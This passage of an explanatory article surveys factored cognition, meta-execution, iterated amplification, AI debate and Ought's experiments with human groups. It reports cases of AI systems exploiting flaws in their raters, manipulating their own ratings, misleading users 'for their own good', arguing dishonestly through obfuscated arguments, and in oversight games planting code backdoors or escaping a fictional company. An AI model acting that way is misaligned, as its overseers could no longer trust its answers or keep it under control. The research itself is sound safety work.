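Members who divide every question and want only to help can still divide one wrongly. In a discussion with Christiano about training AI systems, one commenter compared meta-execution to programming. A programmer also breaks a task into smaller ones, and can do this wrongly even if every part works.

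Suppose a member wants the full cost of a repair. She asks one colleague for the total on the builder's invoice, and he reports 1,200, which includes 20% tax. She asks another to add 20% tax to 1,200, and he replies 1,440. Both answers are right, but the group overstates the cost by 240. Voting won't help if every copy of the first member would divide the question the same way. Splitting the question into smaller pieces could make things worse, because each new split is another chance to misunderstand what a number includes.

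The commenter also worried that a system that learns by trial and error to earn the group's approval might find such flaws and exploit them. If the group always counts tax twice, for example, a system that recommends builders could earn better ratings by favouring those who leave tax off their invoices. Making each member harder to attack wouldn't fix this, because the flaw doesn't belong to any one person.

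Checking the pieces one at a time can also miss problems in how they fit together. Another critic made this point about training systems on separate ratings for each small decision. If two copies of an AI have to meet, the station and the café may be equally good choices, but the copies won't meet if they choose different places. In a computer program, a single wrong character can make everything around it useless. Christiano replied that a judge should rate each decision by the difference it makes to the whole, and acknowledged that this can fail. If a prize requires three correct answers and the system has none, getting one right makes no difference, so the ratings give it no reason to improve. He would leave it to the judge to reward partial progress, which she can do only if she can see what the parts are meant to produce together.

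The group could look for bugs by having two sets of members divide the same question differently and comparing the results. This would have caught the error in the repair bill if the second set had simply asked what the tenant has to pay. It would miss a mistake that both sets make, such as not asking whether the landlord should pay instead.

### A group that misleads for good reasons

A group could also understand its user perfectly, divide the question correctly and still decide not to answer it. A philosophy student argued that if the person at the centre of HCH wouldn't try to mislead us, HCH wouldn't either. One commenter replied that this doesn't follow, because we can't infer much about what a person would do with a trillion dollars from what they wouldn't do without it. HCH gives its members comparable new powers, so their plans may change even if their values stay the same.

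The commenter gives a deliberately contrived example in which someone asks HCH for the capital of France, and the person inside knows that the reply "42" will save the world and any other reply will doom it. He replies "42", failing at the task because he cares about the people who set it. In a more realistic case, the group may find that answering a different question would do a thousand times as much good, and answer that one instead. It might also manipulate its users if it judged that they were about to do something terrible and there was no time to persuade them honestly.

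The student answered that an early system could be a meek research assistant, which works on whatever people ask even if they ask the wrong thing. But HCH was supposed to be trustworthy because it does what a trusted person would do. If designers want it to stick to the task when that person wouldn't, they need another reason to trust it. Blocking every reply that strays from the task wouldn't give them one, because a person who believes that "42" will save the world will look for a permitted reply that conveys "42".

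In theory, Christiano's requirement that members be corrigible rules this out. A corrigible member is honest and leaves the user in control, so she doesn't deceive the user even for the user's own good. The commenter's objection therefore applies most directly to a group of ordinary decent people, many of whom would lie to prevent a disaster. To build a corrigible group, one would have to find or train members who wouldn't lie even when convinced that a great deal depended on it.

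Small messages may reduce the temptation, since a member who sees only "What is the capital of [pink]?" doesn't know that the world is at stake. But some other member may know, and the whole group may act on that knowledge. A user who caught the group manipulating her would then have trouble telling from its behavior whether it had turned against her or was trying to save her.

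## How does it relate to iterated amplification and to debate?

Meta-execution is one way to carry out the amplification step in iterated amplification. A fast model then learns from a limited number of the group's answers. In a March 2017 post, Christiano called meta-execution his preferred way to do amplification and set a target for the resources the whole method would use.

### Two rounds of the cycle

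Let A₀ be a model that can do one member's job. In the first round, the operators run groups of A₀ copies for up to 1,000 operations per question, and save 100,000 questions with the groups' answers. They then train a new model, A₁, to give those answers immediately. Some of the questions ask what a member should do after reading a certain message, so A₁ can also serve as a member. If the training works, A₁ chooses each operation about as well as a group of A₀ copies would after 1,000 operations.

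In the second round, the members are copies of A₁, again with a budget of 1,000. Each answer now draws on the equivalent of up to a million operations by A₀ but requires only 1,000 runs of A₁. The operators use another 100,000 of these answers to train A₂, and so on.

Each round therefore takes 100 million runs, plus the training. Without distillation, the answers in the second round would take 100 billion runs of A₀, and each later round would multiply the number of runs by another thousand.

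A₁ will usually be somewhat weaker than the group it imitates, because it can do only the things that the group could do and that the learning algorithm could learn. So amplification has to add more ability in each round than distillation loses. Christiano argued that if amplification can eventually get past every level of ability short of the highest, the cycle won't stall before it reaches the limit of the learning algorithm. He admitted that "capability" was a leaky abstraction in this argument. In *Capability amplification* he judged amplification less tractable than the other research problems he had outlined.

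Failures can build up too. If the first model has a one in a million chance of acting against its user, and each round makes that ten times more likely, the chance rises to one in a hundred after four rounds. The amplification step would have to bring the failure rate back down in each round, which is the purpose of reliability amplification.

### The 20% target

For his cost estimate, Christiano assumed that the amplified overseer rates what the model does and that the model learns to earn higher ratings. He wanted this to cost little more than training a similar system without such precautions. As an example of an extra cost he would be happy with, he gave

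10% + 0.01% × 1000 = 20%.

The 10% covers changes to training. A model that learns from ratings may need more training than one with a fixed score to aim at, and still more if it has to stay harmless on inputs unlike any it trained on. The 0.01% is how often the overseer gives a rating, once every 10,000 runs of the model. The 1,000 is the cost of one rating, measured in runs. Ratings therefore add the cost of 1,000 runs to every 10,000 ordinary runs, which is the other 10%.

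This calculation leaves out the cost of training several models. Training ten models one after another, each from scratch, costs about ten times as much as training one, so the 20% hardly matters. Christiano suggested starting each model from the one before it, or keeping a single model that improves continuously and helps rate its own work. He thought the single model more practical, although he warned in the same post that such a model might manipulate its own ratings.

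Meta-execution makes the target hard to meet. Christiano's example budget of 10⁹ operations is a million times larger than the 1,000 in his calculation, so to keep the overhead from ratings at 10%, the group could rate only one run in ten billion. A budget of 1,000 would be manageable, and the question about the tenant's beagle took only 12 operations. But members who read plain text letter by letter need about two looks per letter, so 1,000 operations would cover roughly 100 words. Reusing saved decisions would reduce the work. Letting members read whole phrases would too, at some risk to security.

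### When the person reads the whole task

Christiano also described a simpler way to amplify. A person gets an hour to think about a task and can consult the current model thousands of times. Her final answer is the output of the amplified system. She can read the task herself and see whatever the model tells her.

To answer the tenant's question, she would read the whole lease and probably notice the letter about the beagle on her own. She might ask the model about the law on pets and whether a later letter overrides a lease. If the lease were in French and she knew French, she could rely on her intuition for the language.

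She would also read any attack hidden in the papers, and her assistant might pass her another. To reduce that risk, meta-execution gives up much of her skill. The simpler version is still a sensible first test, because people who can't divide a task when they can read all of it are unlikely to do so when they see only a few words at a time.

### Debate follows one line of argument

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a scheme they had found while trying to understand amplification better. Two AIs each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks as the winner the one that said the most useful true things. The scheme depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. If that is true, training the AIs to win should teach them to be honest.

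In one example of debate, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater picks the strongest reply to the last statement instead of listing everything about beaches, weather and prices, so the debate follows one path through the tree of possible arguments. The judge can treat this path as evidence about the whole tree because either debater would have taken a different path if it had offered a better chance of winning.

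The same method works for counting. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,498 prime numbers below one million. She must also say how many of them are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge does some addition and subtraction and tests one number for primality, while a group that counted the primes directly would have to test nearly a million.

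Irving and colleagues show that perfect debaters can settle every problem in PSPACE if the judge can do any calculation whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. They expect amplification to have similar power if its tree of questions is no deeper than the debate is long. The result for weak HCH covers EXP, which includes all of PSPACE, because it allows a much deeper tree.

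### Six questions instead of 111,111

Suppose every question divides into ten smaller ones, and this continues for five levels below the original question. A group that works through the whole tree answers

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111

questions. In a debate, Alice answers the original question and the ten below it. Bob picks one of the ten answers to dispute, Alice defends it with ten more answers, and they continue in this way to the bottom. The disputed path contains six questions, including the original one, and the judge has to settle only the last. Christiano's game about a picture's pixels works in the same way.

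Distillation greatly reduces the difference. Once a model can answer the ten questions below the original one, the person at the top divides one question, reads ten answers and combines them. She deals with eleven questions, and the other 111,100 affect her answer only through the model's training in earlier rounds, which she trusts to have worked. In a debate, the judge trusts Bob to have found the weakest of Alice's answers, which he can do only if he knows a good deal about the branches that nobody discusses.

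Debate has a clearer advantage when people would struggle to think of the right subquestions. Suppose there are 1,000 possible holiday destinations, and a person can only say which of two she prefers. A group would need 999 comparisons, arranged in a tree about ten levels deep. In a debate, Alice names a destination and Bob names a better one if he can, so the judge makes only one comparison. Irving and colleagues point out that amplification could gain the same advantage by training the model that asks the subquestions to expose inconsistencies in the answers, rather than to ask what a person would ask.

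"AI safety via debate" reports a test of a simple form of debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from six of its non-blank pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two players who could see the whole picture took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest player beat all nine possible lies on 88.9% of the pictures. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

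In these experiments, the liar had to name its false digit before the game began. When it could wait to see which mistake the judge was likely to make, the honest player's share of wins fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The players also could not lie about the pixels they revealed, whereas a debater who summarises a lease can lie about what it says, although the judge could ask to see the disputed line.

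### What the human does and reads

| | Person with assistants | Meta-execution | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her job | Divide the question and combine the answers | Choose one small next step at a time | Decide who won a short argument |
| What she reads | As much of the task as she has time for | A few short messages | The question, two answers and one line of argument |
| Who wrote it | The user and her assistants | Mostly other members | Two AIs that training rewards for convincing her |
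| How she could go wrong | She reads an attack anywhere in the task | Members divide the question badly, or pass on an attack in their own words | She believes a lie that the other debater fails to refute |

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares debate with factored cognition, because a debate also narrows until what remains is easy to check. The main difference for the human is that members in meta-execution divide the question themselves, so they must be able to think of good questions and notice when a division goes wrong. A debate judge doesn't have to think of questions, but she must be able to recognise the better argument about the point in dispute.

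A judge may be able to do this without understanding the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice claims that a lemma on page 1729 is the first mistake. Eventually the two sides might agree on three statements about functors, a concept from advanced mathematics, and disagree only about whether a fourth follows. A judge who has never heard of functors could still check that step, much as a member of a meta-execution group can work with pointers she has not opened. Irving and colleagues expected the example to make readers uneasy, and they thought experiments were needed to find out how well real people can judge such steps.

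The judge's own opinions could also bias the verdict. People tend to accept an argument when they already believe its conclusion, and a debater could exploit this. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, training them, or choosing people who do well on tests of this bias. A meta-execution group could try to avoid the problem by hiding the conclusion behind a pointer.

In debate, the judge hears from two skilled persuaders, while a member of a meta-execution group mostly reads messages from colleagues who are trying to keep her safe. Irving and colleagues think a single short sentence is unlikely to take control of a person's mind. They would keep statements short, so that an attack takes several turns and the other debater has time to expose it. This defence resembles Christiano's use of small messages, but it works only if the warning arrives before the attack succeeds and the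 judge can tell a genuine warning from a false one.

In 2026 a theoretical result showed how little a debate judge may have to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, represent a question as a circuit of simple logic gates, each of which turns two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts them all or gives the number of a gate whose output he says is wrong. The judge reads that number and then checks three bits, the gate's two inputs and its output. For a circuit with s gates, she needs to read at most

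log₂ s + 3

bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. If the answer depends on every one of the question's n bits, no method can get by with fewer than log₂ n.

The debaters can do the judge's thinking in the same way. Alice writes out every step the judge would have taken, Bob points to one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that whenever a debate of reasonable length can settle a problem, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

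Those 23 bits are fewer than the 26.6 bits that correspond to 10⁸ inputs, the number Christiano felt safe with. So in principle, a judge as restricted as the low-bandwidth overseer could settle a dispute about a calculation with a million steps. However, checking a logic gate takes no judgement, and few disputes about a lease or a reactor can be settled by checking one. In the proof, both debaters also have unlimited computing power, so an honest Bob always finds the faulty gate.

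### When nobody can find the flaw

Real debaters have limits that a dishonest opponent can exploit. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people, with human judges. They fixed several problems with the original rules but could not fix what they called the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument so large or complicated that it is very hard to locate the fatal error in it.

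Suppose, for example, that Alice claims a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two 300-digit primes. The Miller–Rabin test can quickly show Alice and her opponent, Bob, that the number has factors, but not what they are. Alice divides the range of possible factors into ten parts and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these ten claims is false, but to find out which, he would have to factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. Whichever part he picks, Alice divides it into ten again.

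In this case Bob could ask the judge to look at the test instead, but most questions have no such test. The judge also cannot take Bob's word that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say that about any long, correct argument. But if she sides with Alice whenever Bob fails to find the flaw, a dishonest Alice can win by making her argument large. If Bob chooses at random in the tree with ten branches and five levels, and only one of the 100,000 questions at the bottom has a wrong answer, he has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching it.

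In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano suggest that the problem may be an important limitation for iterated amplification as well as for debate. Meta-execution has some protection when members choose how to divide a question. A sensible member might ask for the Miller–Rabin test at the start instead of searching for factors range by range. But members could still choose a bad division by accident. After distillation, the model that answers the subquestions would then probably report no factor in any of the ten ranges, since it can't find one, and the member above would conclude that the number is prime.

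The protection disappears when the group has to judge someone else's argument, which is the use Christiano had in mind. A stronger AI could write a safety case for a reactor with one false claim among billions of plausible ones. If each claim were simple enough to check, a group that checked them all would find the false one, but a group limited to 10⁹ operations may not be able to check them all. Asking the AI for a shorter argument would help only if a convincing shorter one existed. Keeping messages small doesn't help, because every message may be harmless and nearly every claim true.

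### Making the other side state the odds

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward, which is larger the further off he was.

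Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true, and adds that he expects exactly one to be false, so the main claim fails. If Alice picks a subclaim at random and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. On average she makes nothing, and she would do no better by betting that 90% is too high. Bob therefore doesn't need to know which subclaim is false to avoid losing on average. If Alice knew that a subclaim was true and Bob had given it only 50%, she would gain 0.5 every time by betting that 50% was too low.

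The debate then moves down to the subclaim Alice picked. Bob's new estimates have to agree with his earlier one, and Alice can earn a reward whenever they don't. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates. The possible rewards grow each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late in the debate gains more than he could have made her lose earlier.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice in this game can secure a certain minimum average reward against any Bob, however powerful, if she can answer every subquestion that comes up and divides the claim in a stable way. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob with not too much more computing power who keeps her average reward roughly in proportion to how often her answers are right, even if her argument is unstable or obfuscated. They conclude that when Alice's training takes account of Bob's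 best replies, she does best by answering nearly all questions correctly.

An argument is *ρ-stable* if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. When ρ is small, small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning that majority would require discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has only a 25% chance of being discredited, but the majority is certain to fail, so ρ is 4.

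The reactor argument is much less stable if it has ten parts that must all be true. A 10% doubt about each is enough to make the conclusion certainly false, as in Alice's ten subclaims, so ρ is 10. With d levels, the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρᵈ. For five levels, that is about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when ρ is 10, which is no better than letting Bob guess. Even a true argument will fail if it is too unstable for the ρ the designers chose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having computers check mathematical proofs, where every step matters, and reserving the new kind of debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

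Bob's task may also be harder than "not too much more computing power" suggests. The bound on his work includes a factor of 2 to the power of 3q, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion, so the method suits arguments that divide into only a few parts at a time. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing him requires the right answers in advance, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds him. The paper includes no experiments. Its July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

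Members of a meta-execution group could use the same idea by replying with probabilities. A member who receives ten replies, each given with 90% confidence, has a reason not to conclude that all ten are true. But Bob's odds are good because Alice profits whenever they are wrong, and nobody in the group has Alice's role. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and someone would have to design a similar check for the group.

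### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

Iterated amplification also assumes that each model in a series can safely oversee a slightly stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such oversight would succeed in four games between language models. In each game, a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something. The researchers had many models play both roles against one another and compared each model's skill in each role with its general ability. They measured general ability by the model's score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between chatbots' replies.

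Engels and colleagues measured both skill and general ability in Elo points, the chess rating system. A player who is 400 points weaker should win about one time in eleven. They then calculated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw one that was 400 points ahead in general ability, either directly or through a chain of models in between. Each model in the chain becomes the Guard for the next, and every step has to succeed. If a chain had two steps that each succeeded 72% of the time, the chain would succeed about 52% of the time.

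| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As five villagers, find the one player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault that another model has put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Success becomes even rarer as the gap widens. Debate did best partly because more capable judges judged better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the Houdinis more than the Guards, but mainly because stronger models more often produced a working backdoor. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those from weaker models.

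Engels and colleagues estimated these percentages from lines fitted to the results of single games, and did not train and test a chain of models. The games are also rough substitutes for real oversight. In Wargames, another language model narrates the story and decides whether the AI has escaped, and planning an escape in a story is much easier than carrying one out.

None of the four games tests meta-execution. The Guard in Backdoor Code gave five separate verdicts and used the majority verdict, but no Guard divided its task among copies of itself. In iterated amplification, the overseer at each step would be a group of copies, which should be more capable than any one of them. A closer test would give the Guard in Backdoor Code a budget of 1,000 operations, let its copies examine the program piece by piece, and compare the result with that of a single Guard that reads the whole program.

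## What happened when people tried to work this way?

One person can try the method by playing every member in turn. Christiano's *dwimmer* is a small program for doing this. The user types commands to ask a question, open a pointer or reply. She might ask for the sum of the squares of a list whose first element is 7 and second is the length of "hello". The answer is 49 + 25 = 74. For every question, she gets back a reply and a channel for follow-ups.

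Dwimmer, which Christiano describes as a rough prototype, stores rules for answering questions and reuses them. A new copy can answer almost nothing because it has no rules yet. If a line looks wrong, the user can type "correct" and the line's number, and the program deletes the rule behind it and asks her what to do instead. Someone who uses dwimmer alone can learn which questions break into small steps, but she can't learn how well people work without context, because she has already read the whole question when she answers its parts.

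### Ought's tools

Ought wanted to test the idea with groups, and by July 2018 it had two programs (Ought, 2018). Mosaic was a web app in which users built trees of questions and answers with pointers. Patchwork ran from the command line and was meant to support several users and reuse their saved actions. Ought had tried Mosaic only informally, with one user at a time. It planned a test with about five people to find out how much harder a question becomes when its parts go to people who can't see one another's work. A manager would hand out the parts. In December, Ought reported that the manager's job had turned out to be harder than expected, so it had automated the job.

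Derek Elkins developed Affable, the successor to Patchwork, and used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which one can write any program. He worked through two short expressions by hand. By reusing the decisions saved from those two, Affable could then evaluate every other expression, including ones whose evaluation never finishes. But there is an exact procedure for evaluating such expressions, and nobody had one for the questions the groups had to answer.

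### Reading tests in ninety seconds

Late in 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with Mosaic. Each had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations, who put in about 50 hours of work across all the sessions. In all but one session, they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Each participant saw one small question at a time and usually had 90 seconds for it.

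Groups took at least one to two hours to answer a reading question that takes one person five to ten minutes, so they finished only a few of the questions they tried. Ought thought they could have solved many or all of the questions with more time. Ought also found that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and came to prefer limiting how much they could read and write, for example to 400 characters. A limit of this kind is closer to meta-execution, which restricts what each person sees but not how long they think.

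Participants also disagreed about how to work together, for example about whether to return time they couldn't use well. To save labour, Ought introduced "oracles", people with full background information and no limit on their time. The oracles answered the subquestions that would reveal least about whether the work could be divided, and left the rest to the other participants.

Ought concluded that the method seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and suspected that its trials had not yet reached the hardest part. It would have been hard to conclude much more from so few finished questions.

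### Forty puzzles in ten-minute turns

Ought also tried a looser arrangement, a relay suggested by Buck Shlegeris. Volunteers took turns at puzzles from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that require both an insight and working code. Each player had ten minutes with the shared notes and code before a new player took over. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that 103 programmers volunteered between September and November 2018. They started 40 puzzles and solved four. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

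The low success rate is partly due to a shortage of players. They worked for a total of 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, and 15 of the puzzles had five players or fewer. So many puzzles received no more time than one person might have needed. Ought also pointed out that some volunteers couldn't have solved the puzzles alone, so dividing the work may not have caused every failure.

Some relays went well. In one puzzle, players built on earlier work and had the right answer after three turns. In another, the final answer was wrong by only one hundred-millionth. The longest relay had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on a puzzle and failed, probably because of a single faulty line of code. To find it, a player would have had to understand the puzzle and a lot of other people's code in ten minutes.

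One participant remembered opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and using the whole turn to read it. The same participant made the most progress on jobs that didn't require understanding the rest of the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Meta-execution needs jobs like this, but an earlier player had to recognise that a prime test would help.

The relay limited only the players' time. Everyone could read the whole puzzle and everything earlier players had left, so the relay is weak evidence about people who see only fragments. Goldhaber and Evans concluded that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone, but noted that they hadn't compared the two rigorously. Goldhaber later said he couldn't tell whether the puzzles, the teams or the software were at fault.

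Better notes might help. One reader suggested that every few turns, a player should only tidy up for the next player. A participant recalled that players had proposed this themselves during at least one relay. But longer explanations aren't always better. Goldhaber described an experiment where people learned to use a tool and could pass only limited information to the next user. Passing on a theory of why something worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because she stopped experimenting too soon.

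Goldhaber and Evans also regard crowdsourcing, where many people contribute to one project, as a useful source of evidence, but they consider its resemblance to factored cognition superficial. People solving a problem together usually know what the overall task is, whereas factored cognition requires pieces that someone could complete without even knowing the task's subject.

### From doing the work to checking it

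In March 2019, Ought stopped asking groups to produce answers and began asking them to judge answers others had written. For example, instead of listing the nouns in a sentence, a participant had to say which of two proposed answers was better. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. Judging an answer can be easier than producing one, just as checking a finished Sudoku is easier than solving it. If experts can already write good answers, there is no need to rebuild their skill out of small pieces. Ought had also found that producing an answer to any interesting question took an extremely large tree. The new trials were also closer to Christiano's original purpose.

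In these trials, a judge had to decide what the author of an album review thought of the album. She could read at most 650 characters (about 110 words), too few to read the whole review. This limit is still far higher than the two to six words that Christiano's safest set of inputs probably allows. Two experts who had read the review gave her different answers, one honest and one meant to trick her. She could ask them up to six questions, and neither could misquote the review. Each question went to a new judge, who again had to choose between an honest answer and a dishonest one. This continued until a judge decided without asking anything.

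By October, Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months without reaching a final answer. Ought then let the two experts agree on one branch of the tree to explore and concede the rest, which made the trials much more like a debate.

Ought had expected good ways of dividing questions to emerge as more people tried to win. Instead, many participants found tricks that suited album reviews and these particular rules. Ought concluded that a few people, preferably with some knowledge of probability and logic, would have to concentrate on developing better methods. Christiano and Saunders proposed a method in which the judge always asks the experts what procedure to use to choose between the answers, and then follows it. Ought thought this and several other methods were promising but not sufficient.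 By then, more than 60 people were working on the trials for a total of over 150 hours a week, and they still found it hard to divide questions well. That is discouraging for meta-execution, whose members have to find good divisions for themselves.

### One step of an argument

In its next trial, Ought (2020) gave the judges arguments that someone else had divided. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against the subclaims. Each judge saw one step, either the main claim with its subclaims or one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The judges never saw the review. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

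Ought analysed 49 of these arguments, which had 207 steps in total. At least four judges evaluated each step. Ought compared the arguments with two simpler versions, one in which judges saw only the claim and one in which they also saw a few quotations.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
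| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step at a time of a full argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

(The counts in the first two rows add up to the 51 arguments Ought collected.) A group that rejected everything would have been right 51% of the time, so the judges learned something from the arguments. They rarely accepted a false claim, the mistake Ought most wanted to avoid. But they rejected more than half of the true claims, and dividing the argument further made hardly any difference. Ought acknowledged that the results don't show whether the last two versions really differ.

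The percentages also depend on a rule that Ought chose after seeing the data. For full arguments, the best rule came close to trusting the most sceptical judge, failing a step if that judge gave it less than about a 23% chance. Accuracy fell to 59% when the rule used the judgement a quarter of the way up from the lowest, with a pass mark of 50%, and to 55% when it used the middle judgement, with a pass mark of 75%. The rule matters this much because different judges gave the same step very different probabilities. They also tended to believe whatever claim they saw, so averaging their judgements would have let more false claims through.

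Ought examined the failures under the rule with the 50% pass mark. Nine false claims passed, and in eight of them the judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite China's ban on the film. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. The reviewer was actually excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point this out because he could only quote the review, and a quotation can't show that something is missing. Ought proposed letting him make his own claims.

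Quotations could also mislead when the evidence against a claim was spread across several passages. One false claim described a film's activists as high-school students, and the review called them "kids" and "brats". A reader of the whole review would have learned that one of them had finished college, but the evidence for this was hard to fit into 200 characters.

The group also rejected twelve true claims, in six of which the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a reviewer can make it clear that a film is good by describing its heroine's troubles at length and with sympathy, without directly praising the film. This resembles Dai's objection about translation, since someone who reads the whole paragraph gets the point at once but can't easily pass it on in pieces. Ought expected larger arguments to help.

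The trial had other weaknesses. The experts were Ought employees who knew the trial's purpose and were instructed to choose claims that suited this kind of argument. Many judges saw several steps of the same argument, although Ought left out judgements from people who said they had picked up extra context.

Ought concluded that the method can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones but is "brittle", even with only one to five steps. It hoped to move on to arguments five levels deep and to claims about whole collections of books. A reader of *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* later asked why no further results had appeared. The next resources listed in Ought's *Factored Cognition*, from September 2022, are for writing programs that combine calls to language models.

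### Do real organisations show that it can't work?

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought the relay's failure was easy to predict. In 2022 he published what he called a deliberately one-sided rant against dividing problems this way. He described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy. Supporters of HCH say its members would all be trying to help and would not waste time on office politics. Wentworth replied that most real bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, and that bureaucracies work badly anyway because good coordination is scarce.

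Wentworth had heard about the relay from a participant, who said that the notes were mostly useless and that people kept repeating one another's work until one player ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in a single turn. He thought this basically matched the published account, but Goldhaber and Evans also describe players who successfully built on earlier work.

Wentworth's broader evidence comes from ordinary business. Someone who needs a contract but doesn't know the law has to rely on a lawyer who doesn't know exactly what she wants. Wentworth expects them to produce a worse contract than a business owner who is also a legal expert would. People have had this problem for centuries and would profit from solving it, yet he sees no good general solution. Another critic described designing equipment in teams of about ten, whose members constantly had to explain things to one another.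 A problem with a laser might be easiest to solve by changing an algorithm, and only someone who understood both would notice. He expected such a project to collapse if a hundred people each spent a tenth of the time on it.

A commenter objected that groups clearly achieve things that individuals can't, often by dividing the work. As evidence, he said that nearly all companies from the start-up programme Y Combinator that sold or went public for more than $100 million had over 100 employees. Wentworth thought that success leads companies to hire, more than the other way round, and recalled that Instagram had only about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He accepted that some work divides well, as assembly lines show, but asked whether solving alignment involves even one problem that people can't divide without missing something crucial.

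That is a demanding standard, but it is reasonable for a group that has to judge whatever a stronger AI produces. How hard it is to meet also depends on the size of the pieces. If a problem can't be divided but takes one person an afternoon, a group can give it to one member when each has a day to work, but not when each reads only six words at a time.

Another commenter suggested, from experience with a handful of mostly programming projects, that a team's output grows roughly with the square root of its size, so a hundred people would do ten times as much as one. By this rule, the 1.1 billion people in Christiano's guess about general relativity, each working for a day, would do as much as one person working for about 91 years. If no effort were lost, they would do three million years' work. The rule is based on teams of up to a hundred and isn't reliable for a group that large, but the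 difference shows that the number of members alone is a poor guide to how much a group can do.

### Would sharing a goal be enough?

Dai thought that Wentworth was relying too heavily on human organisations. Economists usually explain the inefficiency of firms by assuming that people have different interests, which give each person a reason to claim more credit than they deserve, but the copies of one person in HCH would all want the same thing.

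Wentworth replied that assigning credit is difficult even when people are honest, because a group has to work out which contributions caused a good or bad result. Prices, for example, motivate people, but people also learn from them how much things cost others. He had worked at start-ups of around 20 people that had plenty of trouble coordinating, even though hardly anyone was trying to take undue credit.

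A third participant in the discussion supported him with a story about a shared house. Early in the pandemic, the housemates spent hours each week negotiating what everyone was allowed to do. They later agreed that each person could do as they liked but would pay the house one dollar per "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid. The housemates trusted one another to report their risks honestly before and after the change, but the charge saved them a lot of negotiation.

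Dai pointed out that HCH has an unlimited supply of free labour, and asked why this and a shared goal would not be enough to handle the work of sharing information. That is a good defence of HCH as a thought experiment, but it is less useful for a group with a fixed number of operations, which could use most of them finding out what its other members know.

Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, gave a more practical reason for optimism. A company that introduces a complicated procedure has to train every employee in it, while a group made of copies of one AI has to learn it only once. Wentworth accepted this point, but he thought that if so much depended on it, researchers should make it more central to their proposals and test such procedures on people. Shah also argued that repeated amplification could imitate groups far larger than any human organisation. Wentworth was unpersuaded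 because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

### What failure would have meant

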